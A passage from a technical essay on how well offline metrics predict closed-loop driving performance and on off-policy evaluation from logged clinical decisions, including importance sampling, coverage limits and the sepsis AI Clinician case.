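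Each model then needs an offline score and a closed-loop score from the same trained network with the same settings. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions of a driving model called TCP whose planned paths both average 1.70 metres from the expert's. One version follows its planned path and scored 59.9 out of 100 in closed-loop tests. The other blends that path with steering and pedal commands that the network predicts directly, and it scored 40.7. Using the wrong version's closed-loop score would therefore introduce an error of about 19 points.

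Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. Spearman's, written ρ, measures how closely the two rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. A model with a larger error should drive worse, so the expected correlation for an error metric is negative, and −0.9 would be an excellent result. Many papers report only the absolute value.

A correlation is easier to interpret as the chance that, of two randomly chosen models, the one with the better offline score is also the better driver. If the offline and driving scores jointly follow a normal distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the size of the correlation.

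| Size of correlation | Pairs in which the better offline score belongs to the better driver |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.39 | 63% |
| 0.56 | 69% |
| 0.69 | 74% |
| 0.77 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

The evaluator should also inspect reversals, which are pairs of models that the two scores rank in opposite order. The correlation reflects how common reversals are, but the evaluator has to examine individual pairs to see whether models that crash get better offline scores.

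### Forty-five steering networks

Codevilla and colleagues ran the founding study in CARLA, a simulator of artificial towns with traffic and pedestrians. They trained 45 networks, varying the driving data from 0.2 to 80 hours along with the cameras, network depth, loss and other training choices, and tested each network at 11 stages of training. The networks imitated a program that knew the exact position of everything in the town. They learned only to steer, while the program controlled the throttle and brake, so the results don't cover failures to brake.

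Each closed-loop test consisted of 25 trips, and the main score was the share completed. The main reported correlations come from a town and weather that were absent from training, and they exclude the half of the networks with the worse offline scores.

| Offline measure | Size of correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with noise added to the demonstrator's steering | 0.54 |
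| Squared error, with two side cameras as well | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of commands in the wrong class (left, straight or right) | 0.65 |
| Share of commands off by more than a set fraction of the demonstrator's angle | 0.64 |

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the error formula. Side cameras and added noise both supply views from off the demonstrator's path, so the test starts to measure whether a network can recover. The better formulas gave less weight to a few large errors or ignored small ones. Neither weighting each error by the car's speed nor adding up errors over several steps to catch a steady drift improved on plain absolute error.

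Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average prediction error, both of which often steered differently from the demonstrator. One completed most trips. The other drove straight for a while and then crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. It had made a large steering error in one turn, but the error was too brief to affect the average much.

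Real recordings suggest the same weakness. On videos from Berkeley's driving collection, the weakest of three networks chose the right one of four actions 78% of the time and the strongest 83%. In turns, where mistakes matter more, they were right only 32% and 51% of the time, a much wider gap. Nobody drove a car with these networks, so it is unknown whether the score for turns would have predicted how well they drove.

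Codevilla and colleagues also imitated how a developer ordinarily chooses between versions of a network. In 12 comparisons, each varying one training decision in one town, they checked whether the version with the best offline score was also the best driver. This was true in 6 comparisons when the score was squared error and in 10 when it was the last measure in the table. Since each success rate rests on only 25 trips, some of the "best" drivers may have led by luck. In the familiar town, a network trained with heavy dropout (switching off random parts during training) had half the squared error of one trained without it but completed 19 trips instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

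### Real traffic, forecasts and questions

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-Based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question using nuPlan, a benchmark whose simulations start from real driving logs instead of artificial towns. The benchmark's usual offline metrics are average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the one the human drove, and final displacement error, the distance at the end of the plan. Neither correlated meaningfully with closed-loop driving quality. The method that ranked first in the open-loop part of the 2023 nuPlan Challenge did poorly in closed-loop tests.

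Many driving systems use one program to forecast where other road users will go and another to plan around the forecasts. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether better forecasts lead to better driving. This question differs from whether agreement with the driver predicts safe driving, but the answer is similar. They combined several forecasting models with two planners in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. With the more sophisticated planner, which prepares for several possible futures, the learned forecaster that produced the best driving was a cut-down model that ranked fifth offline. Its driving score was 0.850 out of 1, close to the 0.881 the planner achieved with perfect knowledge of what everyone else would do.

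With the simpler planner, forecasting that every road user would continue in a straight line at constant speed scored 0.697, the same as the full-sized version of that model. Even with perfect forecasts, this planner collided in six of 50 scenes (12%), compared with one (2%) for the more sophisticated planner. Evaluators therefore can't infer much about a system from one component's offline score until they know what the other components do with its output. With only 50 scenes, however, small differences between forecasters may be noise.

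Offline question-answering tests can also be a poor guide to how well a model drives. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes and then on closed-loop driving. MiniCPM-V-4.5 and ZwZ-8B scored almost the same on the questions (45.5 and 45.1), but their closed-loop scores were 5.4 and 0.8.

### Eighty-two versions of one model

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the CARLA experiment under harder conditions. The models controlled speed as well as steering, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

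The two formulas that had done best in 2018 did worse here. The share of commands in the wrong class had a correlation of only 0.22 with driving score, and the share that differed from the demonstrator's angle by more than a set fraction of it had a correlation of 0.56. Aich and colleagues suspect that the formulas did well in 2018 because that test was so simple. Their threshold may also have contributed, since they set the boundary between "straight" and "turning" at 0.5, the midpoint of their steering range, which could put many ordinary turns in the "straight" class.

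Their own metric gives more weight to errors that occur when the network is unsure. The evaluator runs the network several times on the same recorded moment, with a different random part switched off each time. If the outputs vary a lot, their variance u is large. The metric is

Σ β_t × average of (u^γ × L_t)

where each L_t is an ordinary error, such as absolute or squared error, γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights β_t combine the different errors. A small error on a straight road, where all the runs agree, adds almost nothing, while the same error at a junction where the runs disagree adds much more. This metric correlated with driving score at 0.69, which is 0.08 above the best earlier metric. Measuring the disagreement among separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80, at a higher computing cost.

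This improvement may not carry over to other models. All 82 models are variants of one design, TransFuser, which combines camera and laser data. Some are the same network at different stages of training or with 10 to 30% of it switched off while driving. Switching off parts of a network creates a wide range of driving quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights β_t but do not mention using a separate set of models to do so. If they fitted and tested the weights on the same 82 models, 0.69 is too high an estimate for new ones. The metric also gives little weight to the errors of a network that is confidently wrong, because its variance is low.

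Tests on small physical vehicles gave partial support. On short indoor routes with traffic lights and moving toys, error weighted by uncertainty correlated most strongly with every closed-loop measure. On longer outdoor routes, plain absolute error predicted the driving score better.

### Simulating the plan instead of measuring its distance

In NAVSIM's four-second simulations, a controller makes a simple model of the car follow the plan, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark's PDM score is then

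NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A violation of either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. The same plan with no progress would score 7/12, or 0.58.

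*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with published results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around a hazard such as an emergency stop or a difficult merge. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

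| Method | NAVSIM score | No-collision term | Progress term | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
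| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the two overall scores is 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs are reversed. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score for seven methods, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). A useful error metric would give a negative correlation, but this one is weak, and the seven pairs of values in their table give −0.14. Without TCP, which had both the largest error and the lowest driving score, the correlation becomes +0.37, meaning that larger errors go with better driving. The eleven models that Guo and colleagues list with both kinds of score give a correlation of −0.26, or about zero without AD-MLP, the planner that uses no cameras.

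SafeDrive fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, and Wang and colleagues argue that this caution led to penalties for slowness and running out of time. Two details in their data cast doubt on this explanation. The Bench2Drive scores in the table come from a version of the test that reports speed separately and allows more time. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that overtook it. Differences in cameras and network design may explain the drop, and chance may explain part of it. SafeDrive trailed Hydra-NeXt by 7 points and VADv2 by 9, but the same model's driving score varies by about 5 points from run to run, and most of these scores come from a single run.

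The no-collision term correlated weakly with driving score, at 0.45, while progress alone reached 0.83. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little variation to predict driving score with, so the weak correlation doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. The result also depends heavily on one method, SafeDrive, without which the correlation for collisions rises to 0.67. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying just the drivable-area and progress terms ranks the eight methods as well as the full score does. But that shorter formula would not penalize a new model for hitting people to make progress.

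Eight methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval for NAVSIM's correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. For displacement error, the interval around −0.14 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the data don't firmly establish even that NAVSIM's score is the better predictor. Guo and colleagues' own model, iPad, scored 91.7 on NAVSIM but only 65.0 on Bench2Drive, and adding it to the eight lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.83. They had trained iPad to choose among its candidate plans using NAVSIM's formula, and a metric may predict less well once developers train on it.

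### When offline loss and closed-loop failures fall together

The best evidence for offline scores comes from the self-driving company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, any of which could distort the relation between offline and closed-loop results. They therefore kept the architecture and training objective fixed and varied the scale, training 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The data came from 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers.

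The offline loss, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded movements of the car and other road users, fell smoothly as training computation increased. Baniodeh and colleagues then gave models from across the series a short extra round of training to follow a route, and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model produced 128 possible plans, and the software chose one and carried out its first tenth of a second. The number of failed scenarios fell with computation too, following a curve of similar shape:

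failures = a × C^b + K

where C is the training computation, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that more computation would not remove. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, but add that their range of computation is too small to establish the curve as a law.

This kind of comparison is the most relevant to developers, who mostly use offline scores to compare one version of a model with the next, not eight unrelated designs. If a larger version trained in the same way has a lower loss, Waymo's results are a good reason to expect that it will also drive better.

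The result is weaker evidence about safety, because a scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure closeness to the human, which also lowers the offline loss, so some agreement between the loss and the failure count is built in, and the count could fall even if collisions did not. Baniodeh and colleagues also adjusted each model's preference for progress on the same scenarios they used to count its failures, which could make the results look better than they would be on new scenarios. And because scale improved both the loss and the driving results, the study doesn't show what happens when the loss falls for another reason, such as giving the model a shortcut.

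Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also kept one design, but varied only the amount of data, from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations. Average displacement error followed a power law with exponent −0.188, so doubling the data reduced the error by about 12%. The closed-loop score did not follow a power law. Its navigation and efficiency components rose steadily. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once a model follows human paths fairly closely, small further gains rarely affect safety, and that more examples of rare situations would help more.

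The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the aspects of driving closest to imitation, such as following the route at a human pace, improved along with the offline score. Zheng and colleagues reported safety separately and found that its gains slowed. Waymo reported only a single count, which would not reveal such a slowdown. However, Zheng and colleagues used 1,300 recordings for the open-loop test and 100 reconstructed scenes for the closed loop, and say that the two settings were not fully aligned. They also plotted error on a logarithmic scale and the closed-loop score on a linear one. Because the closed-loop score has a maximum, it must level off eventually, so it would be fairer to compare error with the points each model lost.

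### What a simulator can get wrong

These studies treat closed-loop scores as the truth in every correlation, but most of those scores come from simulators. The simulated behaviour of other road users is a common source of error. Replayed traffic, as in NAVSIM, follows its recorded path whatever the tested car does. Reactive traffic responds to the car, using either a formula for keeping a safe distance or a model trained to imitate people. Waymo's simulations mixed replayed road users with imitation-trained ones.

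Suppose a recorded car follows 30 metres behind the tested car, both at 15 metres a second. The tested car slows to 10 metres a second as a precaution at a junction. A real driver behind would brake, but the replayed car holds its recorded speed, closes the gap at 5 metres a second and hits the tested car after six seconds. A 15-second test would record a collision that real traffic would probably have avoided, unless its rules disregard rear-end collisions like this one. NAVSIM's four-second test would end with the cars still 10 metres apart and record nothing unusual.

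Replay can also hide danger. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts in narrowly. A real driver might brake hard or swerve into another lane, but the replayed car continues along its recorded path, and the plan passes if the two cars don't touch. Replay can also make cautious driving look better than it is. A car that never enters a small gap may wait at a junction indefinitely in reactive traffic, but a short replay ends before the delay matters.

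Reactive traffic has its own faults. If every simulated driver brakes in time, a pushy agent scores well because the others prevent the collisions it would have caused. If the simulated drivers come from imitation learning, they may have the same weaknesses as the agent under test. Replay exposes every model to the same traffic, which is why Bouzidi and colleagues chose it. Running both kinds of test is sensible because it can reveal a model that passes only when other drivers give way.

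A simulator's physics and appearance can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA simplifies momentum and friction and has no potholes or brick roads. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulators often reproduce rare situations and unexpected human behaviour badly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) excluded scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because its simulator could not handle them. This reduced the collection from more than 400,000 scenes to about 90,000, and closed-loop scores on the remaining scenes do not measure how an agent responds to red lights.

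An agent can also pass a closed-loop test for the wrong reasons. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on driving networks' internal signals to recover the networks' predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. Networks with good closed-loop results often failed to predict the dangerous vehicle's movement in time when a collision was close. Removing other vehicles at random also made the networks drive worse, although an emptier road should be easier. This suggests that they partly relied on other traffic as a cue and that the ordinary test had not revealed this.

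### Ranking models is not the same as judging harm

An offline score can reasonably rank candidates if the evaluator has calibrated it against closed-loop results on similar models. Those models should share the candidates' design, training objective and controller. The evaluator should also fix the metric before seeing the closed-loop results, or check it on models not used to fit it. The number of models matters because even with 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85. The evaluator has reason to calibrate again if the candidates are trained on the metric or given a new input, such as their own recent speed.

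Evaluators should use the closed-loop measure they care about. Codevilla and colleagues found that the distance between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of trips completed, but only 0.44 with the average share of each route covered. An offline score that predicts how far a car gets may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it hits something.

Under these conditions, if the agent in the running example has 99% agreement and its rivals have 98%, it makes sense to test that agent first. But the ranking doesn't show that the agent is safe enough to use. Suppose ten models cause between 1 and 10 collisions per 1,000 km, and ten others cause between 100 and 1,000. An offline score could rank the models within each group perfectly, with a correlation of 1, and the best model in the second group would still cause ten times as many collisions as the worst in the first.

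Calibration could instead be used to predict the driving score itself from the offline score, but the prediction is usually imprecise. At a correlation of 0.69, the offline score explains 48% of the variation in driving score (0.69²), and the prediction's typical error is 72% of the original spread. If driving scores typically differ from their average by about 10 points, the prediction will typically be off by about 7.

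A driving score also doesn't measure harm. On Bench2Drive, a car that completes its route after hitting one pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that stops safely halfway. SparseDriveV2, which had the highest driving score of the eight methods, completed 70% of routes without an infraction. Its 30% failure rate can't be applied to normal trips, because these routes contain far more hazards than ordinary driving. Even a model that completed all 220 routes, about 33 km in total, without an infraction could still fail on as many as 1 in 74 similar routes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

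## Estimating outcomes from logged human decisions

Closed-loop tests need a simulator or somewhere safe to let the agent act. A hospital may have neither for a program that chooses drug doses, but it does have records of what clinicians did and what happened to their patients. Off-policy evaluation uses such records, gathered under one policy, to estimate the outcomes another policy would produce. Unlike an agreement score, it uses the recorded outcomes, so it could show that an agent does less harm than people despite often disagreeing with them, or more harm despite nearly always agreeing.

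A log records outcomes only for the actions the human took. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) gives this as the reason nobody can simply replay a new policy on old data. If a clinician gave a drug and the patient recovered, the record doesn't show what would have happened without the drug. Every method of off-policy evaluation uses other records to fill in the missing outcomes, so it depends on an assumption about which records are comparable.

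### Importance sampling for one decision

Suppose a log contains 1,000 patients with similar recorded characteristics. Clinicians gave a drug to 500 of them, of whom 170 died, and withheld it from the other 500, of whom 80 died. The agent under evaluation would never give the drug.

Importance sampling reweights the records so that the mix of actions resembles the agent's. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and π\*(a|s) for the human's. The agent's expected harm, summed over the possible actions, is

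J(π) = Σ π(a|s) C(s, a) = Σ π\*(a|s) × [π(a|s) / π\*(a|s)] × C(s, a)

The right-hand side is an average over the human's choices, which are in the log, so the evaluator multiplies each recorded harm by the weight w = π(a|s)/π\*(a|s) and takes the average. In the example, a patient who went without the drug has weight 1/0.5 = 2 and a patient who received it has weight 0. If a death counts as 1 unit of harm, the estimate is (80 × 2 + 170 × 0)/1,000, or a 16% death rate. This estimate is correct only if the untreated patients were otherwise like the treated ones.

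### Importance sampling for T decisions

The probability of a whole record is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the state that followed. Nobody knows how likely each next state was, but that doesn't depend on who chose the action. When the evaluator divides the record's probability under the agent by its probability under the human, those unknown terms cancel, leaving

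w = [π(a₁|s₁)/π\*(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/π\*(a_T|s_T)]

The estimate of J(π) is the average of w × G over all records, where G is the total harm in a record. It needs no model of the road or the patient. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) notes that the estimate is unbiased but can have very high variance.

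The variance is high because a deterministic agent gives probability 0 to every action except its own choice, so one mismatch with the human's action reduces a record's weight to zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 records, each 100 steps long, keep a nonzero weight if mismatches are independent. The last column gives the highest harm rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with seeing no harm in any matching record, if all those records have equal weight.

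| Steps that match | Records that match throughout | Number out of 10,000 | Harm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 59 | 5% |
| 99% | 37% | 3,660 | 0.08% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 9,048 | 0.03% |

### Coverage

Whether the 99% row is reassuring depends on why the human's and the agent's actions differ. Suppose first that in every situation the human takes the agent's preferred action 99% of the time. The 37% of records that match the agent's choices throughout then show complete trips of the kind the agent would make. Each has weight 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the estimate is unbiased.

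Suppose the human always acts the same way in a given situation, and the agent would act differently in 1% of situations. The only logged trips that match the agent's choices throughout are those that never included one of those situations. These trips don't show what happens when the agent acts differently from the human, and no weighting can add that information. The estimate therefore leaves out the decisions the evaluation was meant to test.

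The average weight can distinguish the two cases if the evaluator knows the human's probabilities, π\*. In the first case, it is 0.37 × 2.7 ≈ 1. In the second, every matching record has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the average is 0.37. The missing 0.63 is the share of the agent's trips that the log cannot represent. In practice, evaluators usually have to estimate π\* from the same log, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* points out that this introduces its own bias.

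Coverage is the degree to which logged data contain the situations and actions that the evaluated policy would produce. For importance sampling, the formal condition is that in every situation the agent can reach,

if π(a|s) > 0, then π\*(a|s) > 0

This condition can hold even when an action is too rare in the log for its outcomes to be estimated reliably. A stricter measure, the concentrability coefficient, resembles the ratio M in the limits for behaviour cloning but compares pairs of state and action. It is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a), where d is the pair's frequency under the agent and μ is its frequency in the data. If the agent would overtake on a blind bend once in 1,000 decisions and the drivers in the log did so once in a million, the coefficient is at least 1,000.

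### Effective sample size

When weights vary, a few records can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted records would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 records have weight 1 and one has weight 100, the 101 records give about as much information as four equally weighted ones. For a deterministic policy, Gottesman and colleagues count the records with nonzero weight.

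One study examined treatment for sepsis, in which infection leads to life-threatening organ failure, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended at every step. Those patients were unusual because a short stay offers fewer chances to differ from the policy. They stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients throughout, leaving 96% of the records unused.

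*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that evaluation from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. The same limit applies to any agent, because a log supports the most precise estimates for agents that act like the people in it, and these agents need estimates least.

Some variants of importance sampling make better use of the data. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes but adds some bias. In the sepsis test, the unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100, while the weighted estimates fell within it. Gottesman and colleagues warn that such extreme unweighted estimates are a reason to distrust the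 weighted ones too. Per-decision importance sampling weights the harm at step t using only the choices up to t, since later choices can't have caused it. This helps if harm can occur throughout a task, but much less if the only outcome is whether the patient survives.

Another option is to change the policy so that it gives some probability to several reasonable treatments instead of only one. Many more records then have a non-zero weight. A clinician would choose among the policy's suggestions, which may be desirable anyway.

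### Estimating the missing outcomes with a model

Fitted Q evaluation replaces exact matching with regression. Q(s, a) is the expected total harm from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. The evaluator works backwards:

1. For the last decision, fit a function that predicts the recorded harm from the state and the human's action.
2. For the decision before it, take the harm recorded at that step and add the function's prediction for the agent's action in the next state. Fit a new function to these totals.
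3. Repeat until the first decision.
4. Average the final function's predictions for the agent's first action over the recorded starting states.

The method uses every record, including those where the human and the agent differ. However, step 2 needs a prediction for the agent's action in the next state, and humans may never have taken that action there. In that case the function extrapolates, and the next regression uses the extrapolated value as data. The method assumes that the chosen type of function can represent the true values, and usually also the intermediate totals it is fitted to.

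A model-based estimator learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then runs the agent in that model. The simplest version counts outcomes in the log. If the car skidded in three of 100 logged cases of braking on a wet bend, the model gives a skid a probability of 3%. This works well where the log has many examples. With few or no examples, the model can be badly wrong even though its estimates hardly vary, so a narrow interval is not evidence of accuracy.

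In their sepsis test, Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted by 5% for each interval of the stay. At the actual death rate of 21%, the clinicians' policy was worth about 30. A policy with no deaths and the same average stay would be worth 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require preventing every death and halving the average stay.

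Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights. For one decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

Q̂(s, π(s)) + w × [c − Q̂(s, a)]

where c is the recorded harm and Q̂ is the model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 20% death rate for the 1,000 patients without the drug. It expects 100 deaths among the 500 untreated patients, but the log shows 80. The correction is 2 × (80 − 100)/1,000, or −4 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 16%. As *GrowthHacker* (2025) notes, the result is unbiased if either the model or the human's action probabilities are right.

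*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that with many decisions, the correction also involves a product of weights and so depends on the effective sample size. It offers no protection when both the model and the weights are wrong. In the sepsis test, a weighted doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy was better than the clinicians. The apparent advantage disappeared with weighted importance sampling alone, and Gottesman and colleagues attribute it to the model overestimating how well the policy would do.

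### When even good data are not enough

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that evaluating a policy from logged data can be infeasible even under two favourable conditions. The first, realisability, here means that a weighted sum of d known features gives the exact value of every policy in every situation. The second, feature coverage, means that the data vary as evenly as possible in all d directions. These conditions are enough for ordinary regression to work for a single decision, but any method may need on the order of (d/2)^T samples for a sequence of T decisions.

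Their example has d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only ordinary states, but the agent starts in the special state and moves from one special state to the next. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs. Since the evaluator never observes the special state, it has to estimate that value by multiplying the ordinary states' value by √(d/2), which multiplies any error too. This happens again at every step back from the end. If d is 8 and T is 20, an error of one millionth in the final reward becomes an error of about 1 in the value of the policy. Separating a policy worth 0 from one worth 1 would take about a trillion samples. Showing that the training data "cover the feature space" therefore doesn't show that they cover what the agent will do.

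A newer result concerns people whose choices depend on what they did earlier. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026), a vehicle moves along a road with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can stay in its lane, pass through a gate to lane 0, or pass through a gate to lane 1. At the end it earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 if it is in lane 0 and 3/4 if it is in lane 1.

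Two possible worlds differ only in where the vehicle goes if it holds at the first step, which is lane 0 in the first world and lane 1 in the second. The agent always holds, so its value is 1/4 in the first world and 3/4 in the second. In the logged trips, every action has a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, and both lanes are common. But once a vehicle passes through a gate, the gate determines its lane, and the rest of the trip is the same in both worlds. Only trips that hold all the way help distinguish the two worlds, and they make up (1/3) × (2/3)^(T−2) of the logged trips.

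With 24 steps, that is one trip in about 22,000. Jajoo calculates that even the best possible estimator needs 143,982 logged trips to be right 90% of the time, up from 43 with four steps. With the 100 decisions in the running example, only one trip in 5 × 10¹⁷ would be informative. Seven trips by the agent itself would be enough, however many steps a trip had.

Both results describe worst cases, and evaluation is feasible under stronger conditions. Wang and colleagues show that a linear form of fitted Q evaluation needs only a polynomial number of samples if the situations in the log are close enough to those the agent would produce. Earlier work showed the same when the data cover the features well and the regression can represent the totals it has to fit at every step, not just the final values.

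The most favourable result is in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022). With a limited number of fully observed states, rules that don't change over time, and a total reward of at most 1 per record, the error of the counting model is roughly

√(1 / (K × d_m))

where K is the number of records and d_m is how often the rarest state-action pair occurs. The length of the task hardly matters. If the rarest pair has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 records.

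This is consistent with the hardness results. The special states in the first example never occur in the log, so d_m would be zero. In the two-lane example, the evaluator could make the state fully observed by adding the human's memory to it, but the state "no gate so far" then becomes exponentially rare. In practice, an evaluator can rarely confirm that the recorded state is complete, and people's decisions usually depend on what they did earlier.

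### Testing an estimator where the answer is known

No theorem gives an estimator's error on a particular log, so researchers also test estimators on problems where they can compute the policy's true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests seven estimators on the same simulated logs from a simplified home-visiting programme, in which a family's needs rise or fall depending on whether someone visits. It compares their estimates with the exact value over horizons of 4 to 64 decisions. The logged policy visits the neediest families 60% of the time, and the evaluated policy visits them 90% of the time. The published probabilities imply that the average squared importance weight grows by a factor of about 1.4 per decision. After 16 decisions, 500 records give plain importance sampling an effective sample size of only about two.

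More elaborate estimators do not always help. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares six estimators on one-off decisions. One variant added a small amount of uniform exploration to the human's probabilities, and its typical relative error was within 0.001 of that of ordinary importance sampling on every data set. Two hybrids with automatic tuning ended up no different from the simpler methods they were meant to improve on.

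An evaluator can run the same kind of test by building a rough simulator of the task, generating a log of the same size and length as the real one with a policy that imitates the human, and checking whether the estimator recovers the agent's known value in the simulator. If the estimator fails, that is a strong reason not to trust it on the real log. Success is weaker evidence, because the simulator has no hidden causes unless the evaluator adds them.

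### Sepsis treatment as a worked case

The best-known application is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-III and tested it on records from 128 other US hospitals. They used weighted importance sampling to estimate its median value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 56.9 for the clinicians. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

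A few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, showed why both kinds of evidence can mislead. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose their own learned policy recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agreed. But the plots for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody were U-shaped too. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the never-treat policy agrees mostly with the records of patients who were less ill. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, it also scored better than every other policy tested, including the clinicians'.

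The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option with almost no recorded outcomes. The policies also depended on how the patient's state was defined. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

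*Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a sepsis data set, in which the measured performance of algorithms varied significantly with the metric and the formulation of the problem. In *Smart Imitator*, all seven learned policies had lower estimated mortality than the clinicians' 21.4%, but four of them did worse than the clinicians when their value was estimated by importance sampling. The effective sample sizes ranged from 80 to 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' policy.

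#### Hidden confounding

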